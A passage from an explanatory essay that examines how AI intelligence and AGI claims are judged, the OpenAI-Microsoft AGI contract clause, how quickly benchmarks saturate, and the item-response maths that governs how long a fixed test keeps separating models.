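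Someone could easily invent such a requirement just to exclude machines. The student's version is more convincing because it already applied to people, who could hurt a friend by ignoring it. We can roughly check whether a newly stated criterion is genuine by asking whether people used it on one another before any machine came along.

### Skill and the efficiency of learning

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests, proposed a more systematic way to decide which successes to discount. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, rather than skill at a particular task. Developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or supplying huge amounts of practice. High skill is therefore weak evidence of how well a system learns, unless we know how much knowledge and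 practice it was given.

If two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million, a test of playing strength would give them equal scores. On Chollet's account, the first program is far more intelligent, provided its makers didn't build in knowledge of similar games.

The distinction gives a reason to discount Deep Blue whether or not it won. Its engineers designed it for chess, so its skill came largely from them. AlphaGo did learn, but it played far more games than any person could in a lifetime, so it was an inefficient learner by this measure. Turing's remark about cheating is close to this idea.

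Chollet's tests use unfamiliar puzzles so that skill built up for particular tasks will help less. He was trying to lower the share of narrow systems that pass. That share can't fall to zero, because once developers know the format, they can train systems on similar puzzles.

Chollet and his colleagues have replaced their own test twice, so they could be accused of moving the goalposts. gus1365199 defends them with a distinction from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. When a prediction fails, researchers can adjust their theory in a way that leads to new predictions, or they can merely explain the failure away. When astronomers found that Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it should be, and found Neptune. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe kept adding circles to their model to fit the motions already observed, but the added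 circles did not help them predict anything new.

On this view, each ARC-AGI test resembles the search for Neptune because its makers say beforehand which abilities they think AI systems lack. A commentator who only says after each success that the machine still isn't intelligent makes no such prediction. The abilities named for ARC-AGI-2 included combining several rules and interpreting symbols. Those for ARC-AGI-3 included exploring an unfamiliar environment and working out the goal.

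The comparison is a little generous, however. Astronomers could have looked and found no planet, whereas people who build tests around what current systems do badly can count on low scores at first. Those low scores don't show that the missing ability is central to intelligence. It would be better evidence if systems that later pass also improved at quite different tasks that need the same ability. But this approach at least leaves a written record of what the researchers expected, so others can tell if they change their minds.

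### Has artificial general intelligence arrived?

The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, according to Scientific American. It became popular in the 2000s, when people found it useful for distinguishing a hoped-for system with many abilities from existing systems, which could do little more than filter spam or detect card fraud. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that the term worked better when AGI was a long way off. Today's best systems meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'.

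People who have argued over whether AGI has arrived have not all used the same definition. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Three days later, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". The consultancy Forrester agreed in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) had already made the same claim about earlier models, and Marcus, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro had disagreed with it.

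| Whose definition | What counts as AGI |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work |
| Chen and colleagues | Broad competence like a person's, up to expert level in several fields, without the need to surpass everyone |
| Marcus and co-authors | Robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones |
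| Forrester | Software that pursues goals across domains by learning skills, collaborating and building tools |

Chen and colleagues consider three levels of increasingly demanding evidence rather than a single test, according to Johnson's article for the University of California. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, enough to pass a Turing test. The middle level includes olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think frontier models have reached the lower two levels, and that it would be unfair to demand the highest, because very few people reach it and we still regard the rest as generally intelligent. They also accuse some sceptics of always predicting that machines will fail at something just beyond their current abilities, then making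 a new prediction after each success.

Relying on many tests is sensible because a trick that works on one may not work on the others, but a long list of passes is only as persuasive as the assumption that no single trick explains them all. If the starting estimate is the same 10%, and 95% of general systems and 50% of narrow ones would pass each of three weaker tests, one pass raises the estimate to about 17%. Three passes raise it to about 43% if the tests are independent. If one trick gets a narrow system through all three, the second and third passes add no evidence and the estimate stays at about 17%.

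Marcus and his co-authors think such a shortcut exists. They say that developers train models on the tests themselves or on very similar material, and that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a classic psychology experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen before. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. Marcus and his co-authors also cite a comparison of how people and language models rate the reliability of news outlets. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers.

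That is the right kind of evidence, because it comes from observing how the models behave rather than assuming they are narrow. But it is out of date for frontier models, since the reply appeared months before Astra and cites work from 2025.

Marcus gave a more specific reason before Astra's release, when news of its mathematical results led some people to say that AGI was near. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, he calls this a fallacy of composition, mistaking success at one part of thinking for success at the whole. He says that mathematics and programming suit today's methods unusually well because developers can generate endless practice problems with answers they know are correct, and software can check a model's work, but nobody can generate or check military strategies in that way.

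By the standard set out earlier, this is a fair reason for discounting Astra's mathematics. Marcus proposes a specific, narrow route to the results, and he says he has been making the point since at least January 2025, after he and Davis said something similar about Go in 2019. His explanation also leads to the testable prediction that Astra will do much worse at open-ended tasks whose results are hard to verify. If later models do as well at those tasks as at mathematics, he will need a different objection.

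On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but denied that its success on ARC-AGI proved it was AGI. He thought the key question was how robust its abilities were, and he called the whole post very tentative. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, also said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the same outlet that the word "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the foundation also noted that its closed puzzle environments don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

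Forrester accuses Marcus himself of moving the goalposts. It says he helped develop one definition of AGI but now points to ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, several of which seem to require superintelligence. The dates don't support the charge very well. Marcus and Brundage made the bet at the end of 2024, well before Astra, so he did not invent the tasks to exclude it. On the day of Astra's release, he said that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. Forrester has a better case that the tasks are too hard. If most people would fail them, a machine's failure shows little about whether it has the kind of general intelligence people have.

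Forrester also fixed its criteria in advance, in August 2025, and says that Astra now meets them at the lowest of four stages, which it calls competent AGI. Astra wrote its own software tools while playing unfamiliar games and learned as it played, though it retained nothing after the session ended. But Forrester describes this stage as effective work "within a specific domain under close supervision". That sounds more like a narrow system than a general one, and it is far from the "highly autonomous systems" in OpenAI's charter. Fixing a definition early helps prevent people from changing it to suit the result, but it doesn't ensure that the definition is good.

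Huang gave no definition. Marcus, quoted by Forrester, called this an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports a check that neither side designed. Economists say that if AI were about to cause explosive growth, real interest rates should already have risen, since people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. Financial markets did not react to Huang's claim. This is evidence about what investors expect from AI, but a system could be generally intelligent without causing explosive growth.

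The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She says it began as a marketing term, used in a 1950s funding proposal to group unrelated projects. Salespeople benefit from the term because it makes separate systems for folding proteins, playing chess and translating text sound like one flexible machine. Attempts to define it rely on human intelligence, which she considers just as poorly defined, or on a vague similarity to people. She asks whether a system counts as AI if it can do something that only people could do before, or only if it can do anything that people can do. If she is right, nobody can meet or change the criterion for AGI, because nobody has defined it clearly enough.

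Her point about separate systems fits Deep Blue better than it fits frontier models, since a single model now translates, writes software and solves mathematics problems. Her point about definitions doesn't depend on that one, and the table above partly supports it, because one system could satisfy Forrester's definition and fail OpenAI's. But people can give up the word and still find out whether a given model can do a given job without supervision.

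Another complaint is that people are lowering the standard for intelligence to suit machines. *How AI Sets Limits for Human Aspiration* argues that "intelligence" is coming to mean the tasks that AI can do. Companies advertise their models' results on law-school admission tests and advanced placement exams, even as institutions abandon such tests because they perpetuate inequality and measure human capacity badly. The essay makes a similar point about research on games, where "play" has come to mean making permitted moves in order to win, although people who play Go or poker together are usually doing much more than that.

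Lowering the standard for intelligence is the reverse of the AI effect, and both could be happening at once. Santoro and Monin's readers put more weight on what machines lack, while companies put more weight on what machines do well. The lower standard also avoids the problem of narrow systems, but in a way that should make us suspicious. If intelligence just means passing the exam, any system that passes is intelligent by definition, but we learn nothing about what else it can do.

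### The contract clause that depended on AGI

For years, a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft said that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI reached AGI, so both companies had a practical reason to settle the definition. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defined AGI, but too vaguely for a contract with so much money at stake.

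An unpublished 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly used a different criterion for AGI. OpenAI would reach it by having systems capable of earning the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This is much easier to check than general intelligence. But a narrow system would meet the criterion if it sold well enough, and a general system might not if its makers gave it away.

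In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an expert panel would decide whether AGI had arrived. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) announced, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI, and the companies would share revenue until the panel confirmed that AGI had arrived. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel's decision or 2030, whichever came first. The announcement did not include the criteria the panel would use. In February 2026 the companies said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for applying it had not changed.

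The clause seems to have ended two months later. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced amended terms. Its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but the total is now capped. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison concludes from the wording about technology progress that the clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same.

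The Decoder cites a report that the immediate cause of the amendment was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft feared would breach the existing contract. OpenAI said the amendment was meant to provide simplicity and certainty. The change therefore does not prove that the companies found AGI impossible to define.

The terms changed about four months before Brockman said that OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the October terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel and could have freed OpenAI from Microsoft's exclusive rights. Under the April terms that OpenAI published, neither company's payments or licences depend on whether Brockman was right.

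## Are benchmarks being exhausted faster than they used to be?

One chart did much to popularize the claim that benchmark lifetimes are shrinking. In September 2020, Facebook's AI researchers launched Dynabench, a website where people write questions meant to fool the best current models. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) justified the project by comparing three well-known tests. AI systems took about 18 years to match people on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and about six years to surpass them on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, they took about a year. GLUE's designers had written in 2018 that solving it was "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods".

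*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) presented the comparison as a chart, which other scientists and magazines used as a quick way to show that AI progress was accelerating.

### How the chart works

In *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), a post for the company Contextual AI, Kiela and three co-authors explain how they placed each score:

position = (score − human score) ÷ |starting score − human score|

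The starting score is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark, so every curve begins at −1 and reaches 0 when a system matches people. For example, if people scored 90% and the first system scored 60%, a later system that scored 75% would appear at −0.5.

This scaling puts handwriting and language on the same chart, but it hides how much the systems had to improve. A curve rises by the same amount whether the first system trailed people by one percentage point or by 40. The chart also measures time only until systems reach the human score, not until they saturate the benchmark, so it understates how long a benchmark lasts.

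The 2023 post added newer language benchmarks, including HellaSwag, in which a system picks the most sensible ending to a passage. SuperGLUE, GLUE's intended replacement, had been exhausted even faster than GLUE, but the curves for later benchmarks were slightly less steep. Kiela and his co-authors attributed this to harder tasks and to a change in method, since researchers had begun to give models few or no worked examples instead of training them on each task. The newer curves were still much steeper than those for MNIST and ImageNet, but Kiela and his co-authors did not find that each generation of benchmarks was exhausted faster than the last.

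The six years for ImageNet also depend on which people we compare the machines with. ImageNet's usual scoring allows five guesses at what a photograph shows. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people (the researchers and a few friends) tried this and scored between 74% and 89%, with a median of 81%. A neural network called AlexNet beat that median in 2012, three years after ImageNet's release. The six-year figure uses a higher standard, the 94.9% scored by the better of two trained annotators, who had learned many of the categories. A machine passed that score in 2015.

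AI Impacts counted from an earlier date, 1998, because people were building image classifiers long before ImageNet existed. By that count, machines took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and another three to match a trained one. The time taken by the same systems can therefore be measured as three years, six years or more than 17.

### What larger samples show

Three famous tests are a small sample. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision, using results from Papers With Code, a website that tracked published scores. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates.

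For a closer look, they kept benchmarks with at least five record-setting results spread over at least a year. This left 654 benchmarks, many with more than one scoring measure, and 1,079 curves of the best score over time. An algorithm sorted the curves by shape:

- 460 curves (43%) rose fairly steadily.
- 378 curves (35%) rose early and then levelled off.
- 241 curves (22%) stayed flat for a while and then jumped.

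Ott and colleagues conclude that a large fraction of benchmarks quickly approached saturation, but they point out that a curve can level off because the best systems have reached the ceiling, because nobody knows how to do better, or because researchers have lost interest. They couldn't establish the true ceiling for thousands of benchmarks, so they scaled each one by the best score anyone had reported. As a result, a neglected benchmark can look much like a finished one. The curves that jumped after a flat stretch are another reason not to declare a benchmark finished too early. The counts also combine benchmarks of different ages, so they don't show whether newer ones levelled off sooner.

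Akhtar and colleagues looked more directly at whether benchmarks still separate the best models. They scored 60 text-based benchmarks on an index that compares the gaps between the top five models with the likely measurement error. Of these, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

The count of 29 is uncertain. When Akhtar and colleagues changed the settings of their index, the benchmarks stayed in roughly the same order, but only 18% to 48% of them, depending on the setting, stayed in the same one of the five bands. It is safer to conclude that saturation is common than that it affects 48% of benchmarks.

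Among benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The abstract says saturation rates increase with age, but the main text calls this trend modest and not statistically significant. However, in a model that also included test size and other features, age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation.

Even a strong age trend wouldn't show that lifetimes have shrunk. Two histories, again with invented figures, show why. In the first, 45% of benchmarks have always saturated within a year of release, and another 10% after about five years. In the second, no old benchmark saturated in its first five years, although 55% have done so since, while 45% of new benchmarks saturate within a year. Today's scores would look the same in both cases, with about 45% of young benchmarks and 55% of old ones saturated. Lifetimes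 have shrunk only in the second history, and we need the date on which each benchmark saturated to tell the two apart.

Akhtar and colleagues also tested whether keeping the questions secret makes a benchmark last longer, and found no meaningful difference. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so they could easily have missed a real benefit. They had more evidence that expert-written benchmarks hold up better than others of similar age.

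Hardly anyone seems to have collected saturation dates systematically. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety but chose not to reconstruct how long benchmarks had lasted before researchers replaced them. Epoch AI says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Stanford HAI says in the *Technical Performance* chapter of its 2026 AI Index that tests meant to be challenging for years are now saturated in months. Both are useful summaries of recent experience, but neither compares newer benchmarks with older ones at the same age.

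### Early and later scores on seven benchmarks

The table gives scores for seven benchmarks that AI companies have often cited. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems.

| Benchmark and release date | Early best score | Later score | Differences between the two |
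|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, November 2019 | About 20% (2020) | 98.5% (September 2026) | The early score came from a contest that limited computing power |
| GPQA Diamond, November 2023 | 39% (November 2023) | 94% (2026) | Models now reason at length before answering |
| SWE-bench Verified, August 2024 | 33% (August 2024) | 81% (November 2025) | Different harnesses |
| Humanity's Last Exam, January 2025 | Under 10% (January 2025) | About 30 points higher within a year | Models and test settings vary |
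| ARC-AGI-2, March 2025 | Under 5% (March 2025) | 85% (February 2026) | Much more computing per puzzle |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, July 2025 | About 5% (July 2025) | 98% (September 2026) | 43 corrected problems replaced the original 50 |
| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) | The score depends on the harness |

Some of the later scores are old, and newer models have probably beaten them, particularly on SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam.

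The FrontierMath comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI found errors in many problems and issued a corrected set in June 2026. The 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is for the corrected set, and the 5% is for the original. With only 43 problems, 98% means the model missed one. The corrections could explain a few points of the rise, but hardly most of it.

The two results for ARC-AGI-3 come from the same model on the same day. They differ in the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which manages the model's memory using features OpenAI designed. Live Science reports that rival developers have no access to that software.

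Whether ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months depends on what we want to know. A buyer who will use Astra with OpenAI's software might reasonably care about the 99.9% score. Someone comparing Astra with other companies' models needs scores from the Standard harness, where models still have plenty of room to improve. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, adds that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch, so a score can need a version number as well as a date.

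GPQA shows how long a test can last after models reach the human score. Experts who had or were studying for doctorates in the relevant fields scored about 65%. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4o scored 49% in August 2024 and Grok 4 scored 87% in July 2025. Models had passed the experts by then, but the best score has since risen by several more points.

Benchmarks can also disappear from company announcements before anyone declares them finished. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists nine benchmarks from the launch graphs. None of the seven benchmarks in the table is among them, though OpenAI published other graphs too. Companies choose graphs that flatter their products, and a model that already scores 98% on a benchmark has little room to show improvement. Several of the nine benchmarks have version numbers, such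 as 2.0 and 5.0.1, so their makers had already revised them.

### Comparing old benchmarks with new ones

The ARC-AGI series allows a better comparison than MNIST and GLUE do, because the same people made all three tests with similar aims. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on it in December 2024, using a lot of computing power. Models reached a similar score on ARC-AGI-2 in 11 months. On ARC-AGI-3 they took a little over five months with OpenAI's harness, but they have not reached that level with the Standard harness.

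The arrival of reasoning models may explain most of this apparently steep decline. o3 was an early reasoning model, which means its developers trained it to work through many intermediate steps before answering. ARC-AGI-1 had been out for years before models used that technique, but they were already using it when they were first tested on the two later benchmarks. In slides on their study, Akhtar and colleagues use ARC-AGI-1 as their example of stagnation, in which models' scores cluster well below the ceiling until a new method arrives. If this explanation is right, benchmark lifetimes dropped once and need not keep dropping.

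The most famous examples also give a biased picture. Ott and colleagues found that about a fifth of the language datasets introduced in 2018 attracted as many papers as all the rest combined. Popular benchmarks get more effort from developers, so they probably saturate sooner than obscure ones. Akhtar and colleagues mostly chose benchmarks that had appeared in at least five company reports, so their sample is relevant to frontier models but not typical of benchmarks in general. The Dynabench team was promoting an alternative to static tests, which gave it a reason to choose striking cases.

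Counting only benchmarks that have already saturated creates a less obvious bias. A benchmark that came out in January 2025 and had saturated by November 2026 can't have lasted more than 22 months. One from the same month that will last five years hasn't saturated yet, so it isn't counted. The newer benchmarks in the count will therefore have shorter lifetimes even if benchmarks aren't saturating any faster. The original comparison had this weakness too. GLUE came out in 2018, so if it had saturated by September 2020, it must have lasted less than three years.

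We could avoid this bias by comparing the share of benchmarks that saturated within two years of release across different release years. Akhtar and colleagues' figure of 42.9% comes close to giving that share for recent benchmarks, although some of them had not yet been out for two years. We would also need the share of older benchmarks that had saturated by the same age. If that share was 10%, benchmark lifetimes have shrunk a great deal, but if it was 40%, they have barely changed.

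Benchmarks also start at different levels of difficulty. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% on a new benchmark, and calls one that starts at 80% already dead. It quotes Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, suggesting questions so hard that models would still score zero after becoming three times better. In the table, the four benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 all started below 10%, while the three older ones started between 20% and 39%. The short lifetimes of the newer tests are more impressive because models had more points to gain.

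A low starting score can exaggerate how much models have to improve if the makers kept only questions that leading models got wrong, as with Humanity's Last Exam. Suppose two models are equally good overall but fail on different questions. If the makers use only the first model to filter questions, it will score near zero, and the second will score higher without being any better. Some early gains on such a test may come from new models making different mistakes.

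How quickly a benchmark is exhausted also depends on its subject. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted trends to scores from language models released between 2019 and 2025. Scores rose by about 9 percentage points a year on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and by about 34 points a year on MATH, a set of competition problems from about the same time. At those rates, a 50-point rise would take more than five years on MMLU and about a year and a half on MATH. Comparing a digit test from the 1990s with a language test from 2018 therefore mixes the effect of the date with the effect of the subject.

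Krakauer calls his conclusions provisional because he had only 39 models, many with no score on some benchmarks. His curve for GPQA also levels off at 92%, but a model has since scored 94%, so a few years of data may not show where the ceiling is.

### Is capability itself growing faster?

Saturation can make progress look slow to people who follow a fixed set of tests. For its 2023 report, the AI Index team at Stanford examined more than 50 benchmarks and compared each year's best result with the previous year's. Vanessa Parli, who helped run the project, said most of them showed "minimal progress" in 2022. The best ImageNet score, for example, had risen by only 0.1 percentage points from 91%. The team left some benchmarks out of the report because their scores had barely improved.

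In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Parli says that the tests could show little further improvement and that researchers needed new ones. She did not conclude that AI had stalled, but someone who saw only the flat scores could have, at a time when ChatGPT was becoming popular.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) presents a method for tracking progress across many tests by putting models and benchmarks on a single scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on this method and gives each model one score estimated from many benchmarks. When an old test saturates, harder ones can still separate the best models, so the ECI can keep rising.

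Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, a change that roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI systems can complete also grew faster, by about 40%, from October 2024. Both are better evidence of acceleration than a list of beaten tests because neither depends on when a particular benchmark reached its ceiling.

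The ECI has risen fairly steadily since then. In data from early September 2026, Epoch AI found that the top score had climbed linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. Models without the reasoning technique had improved by only 6 points a year.

We can turn these rates into a rough prediction about lifetimes. If a benchmark covers a fixed range of difficulty, models that improve 90% faster will cross it in a little over half the time. One that would have lasted three years at the old rate would last about 19 months at the new one:

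36 months ÷ 1.9 ≈ 19 months

If growth stays at the new rate, the next benchmark with an equally wide range should also last about 19 months. The ECI is therefore evidence that benchmark lifetimes dropped sharply around 2024, but not that they kept shrinking over the following two years. If lifetimes stay at 19 months, builders who can make a valid replacement in a year could keep up.

The calculation assumes that newer benchmarks cover as wide a range of difficulty as older ones, and they may not. A test whose questions are all slightly too hard for current models can saturate quickly even when the ECI is rising at its usual rate. ECI points also aren't a natural unit like metres, so progress that forms a straight line on this scale might form a curve on another.

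The newest scores may also show that growth has sped up again. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, puts the best score at 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and asks whether that month's jump is a one-off or the start of faster growth. This is hard to answer because Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new statistical method for the index from 4 November, and Globaia notes that earlier scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI recalculates them. GPT-4's score, for example, is now 122 but was about 126 in an earlier version. Recalculation alone could create a gap of that size between old and new models. To check whether growth has sped up, we would have to compare scores from before and after November that Epoch AI calculated with the same method.

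## Why does a fixed test stop measuring a system that keeps improving?

Even if AI improved at a constant rate, and a test had no faulty questions and stayed secret, the test's scores would eventually stop separating the best systems. This is because scores can't exceed 100%, while capability has no obvious limit. The formula behind the ECI shows how quickly this happens and what delays it.

### How a score depends on capability

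The formula comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Each question has a difficulty D, on the same scale as a system's capability C, and

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where e is about 2.718 and a is the question's steepness. When capability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Steepness determines how sharply the chance changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies the same formula to a benchmark's overall score.

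If we assume a steepness of 0.3 per ECI point, a system 10 points below a question's difficulty has a 5% chance of solving it, and a system 10 points above has a 95% chance. Another 10 points raise the chance only to 99.8%.

A question is therefore most informative about systems whose capability is close to its difficulty. On a test made up of such questions, one extra ECI point adds about 7.5 percentage points to a score of 50%, but only 1.4 to a score of 95% and 0.3 to a score of 99%. Random variation in scores also shrinks near the ceiling, because a system that solves nearly everything misses few questions, but it shrinks more slowly than the gains do. Testers would need about 25 times as many questions to measure capability as precisely at 99% as at 50%, and they can't infer any upper limit on capability from a perfect score.

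*A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, illustrates this with two hypothetical scores on FrontierMath Tier 4. A score of 50% would imply an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% would imply 176 ± 4. The post warns that its simple model exaggerates the uncertainty near the ceiling because it assumes the same random scatter at every score. If the scatter came only from luck on individual questions, the second error bar would be about 1.7 points, still more than twice the first.

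To account for this problem, Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if at least four of the model's benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%.

### How long a test lasts

The same range gives a convenient definition of a test's working life. If all the questions have the same difficulty and steepness, the overall score follows the curve for a single question. At a score of 10%, a(C − D) equals −2.197, and at 90% it equals +2.197. Capability therefore has to rise by 4.39 ÷ a to take the score from one to the other. If the best systems gain r points a year,

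lifetime in years = 4.39 ÷ (a × r)

With a steepness of 0.3, the best systems need to gain 14.6 points. At 7.9 points a year, roughly the ECI's rate before April 2024, this takes 1.9 years. At 15 points a year, roughly the rate afterwards, it takes one year.

Real benchmarks can be much less steep. Epoch AI gives fitted values for two equally difficult benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems).

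| Benchmark | Steepness per ECI point | ECI points from 10% to 90% | Years at 7.9 points a year | Years at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 0.08 | 55 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| ARC-AGI | 0.21 | 21 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Assumed example | 0.30 | 15 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

So the one-year figure is not typical of benchmarks. If a builder could make a test as gradual as WeirdML, it would keep measuring progress for nearly four years, even at the faster rate.

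The ECI's units are arbitrary, with the scale set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The choice of scale doesn't affect the lifetimes, because doubling every score would double the yearly gain and halve the steepness. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system can complete.

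The formula leaves out the time before systems reach 10%. If they start at 1% on the assumed test, they need another 8 points to reach 10%, which takes about six months at the faster rate. The formula is also hard to use for forecasting how long a new test will last. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult the newest benchmarks are, because nearly all the scores so far lie on the flat, lower part of the curve.

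### Mixing easy and hard questions

A benchmark's steepness depends largely on how much its questions vary in difficulty. Suppose every question on test A has a difficulty of 150, while half the questions on test B have a difficulty of 140 and the other half 160. Each question on both tests has a steepness of 0.3.

| Capability of the best system | Score on test A | Score on test B |
|---|---|---|
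| 135 | 1% | 9% |
| 140 | 5% | 25% |
| 145 | 18% | 41% |
| 150 | 50% | 50% |
| 155 | 82% | 59% |
| 160 | 95% | 75% |
| 165 | 99% | 91% |

Test B lasts twice as long, because the best system has to gain 29 points to go from 10% to 90%. But it is less precise in the middle. At a capability of 150, one extra ECI point adds 7.5 percentage points to the score on test A and only 1.4 on test B. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes this as a trade-off for anyone with a fixed number of questions, because spreading them over a wider range of difficulty leaves fewer at each level. Getting both range and precision requires writing more questions.

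The table also shows why a steep score curve need not mean that capability is accelerating. Capability rises by 5 points in every row, but scores on test A rise by 4 points, then 13, then 32, which someone might mistake for a breakthrough. A few rows later the gains shrink again, and the same person might conclude that AI progress had stalled. On test B, progress appears to slow halfway and then recover. These changes of pace come entirely from where the builders placed the questions.

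Ho and colleagues point out that even several benchmarks saturating in quick succession can mislead if we don't know how steeply their scores rise with capability or how their difficulties compare. Combining the benchmarks on one scale helps, but acceleration is still hard to detect. When they simulated data in which capability grew steadily, their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. In real data, the April 2024 speed-up fell just short of the doubling they had set as the threshold for detection, so METR's separate measure, which also shows a speed-up, provides useful support.

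The logistic model simplifies a lot. It treats capability as a single number, but Claude models do better than it predicts on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. It also has scores starting at zero, while scores on multiple-choice tests start at the level of guessing. Still, Ho and colleagues found that its predicted scores matched real ones fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of results.

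The evidence from scores over time is weaker. Krakauer fitted curves to the record scores on five benchmarks and found that an S-shaped logistic curve fit best for only two, MMLU and GPQA Diamond. A straight line fit better for MATH and for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These results don't refute the model, since he had only seven to ten data points per benchmark, and a test with evenly spread difficulties would produce a nearly straight line for most of the time it was in use.

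### An index of saturation

The logistic model needs an estimate of capability. Akhtar and colleagues use only a benchmark's leaderboard, and ask whether the gap between the best models is larger than chance would produce. Their saturation index, which gave the count of 29 saturated benchmarks out of 60, takes four steps:

1. Subtract the fifth-best score from the best.
2. Estimate the random error in that gap. To do this, multiply each of the two scores by its distance from 100%, add the results, divide by the effective number of questions, and take the square root. By default, the effective number is the square root of the real number.
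3. Divide the gap by the error to get a ratio, R.
4. Calculate e^(−R²). The result is close to 1 if the gap is small compared with the error, and close to 0 if it is large.

Take a test with 400 questions on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%. The effective number of questions is 20, so

error = √((0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) ÷ 20) ≈ 0.078

R is then 0.03 ÷ 0.078, or about 0.39, and the index is 0.86. Akhtar and colleagues call an index from 0.7 to 0.9 high saturation, and anything above 0.9 very high. But if we use all 400 questions, the error falls to 0.017, R rises to 1.72 and the index drops to 0.05, which counts as low.

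The same scores on the same test can therefore count as either high or low saturation. A "low" rating also doesn't mean that the models reliably differ, because a gap of 1.72 times the error is below 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

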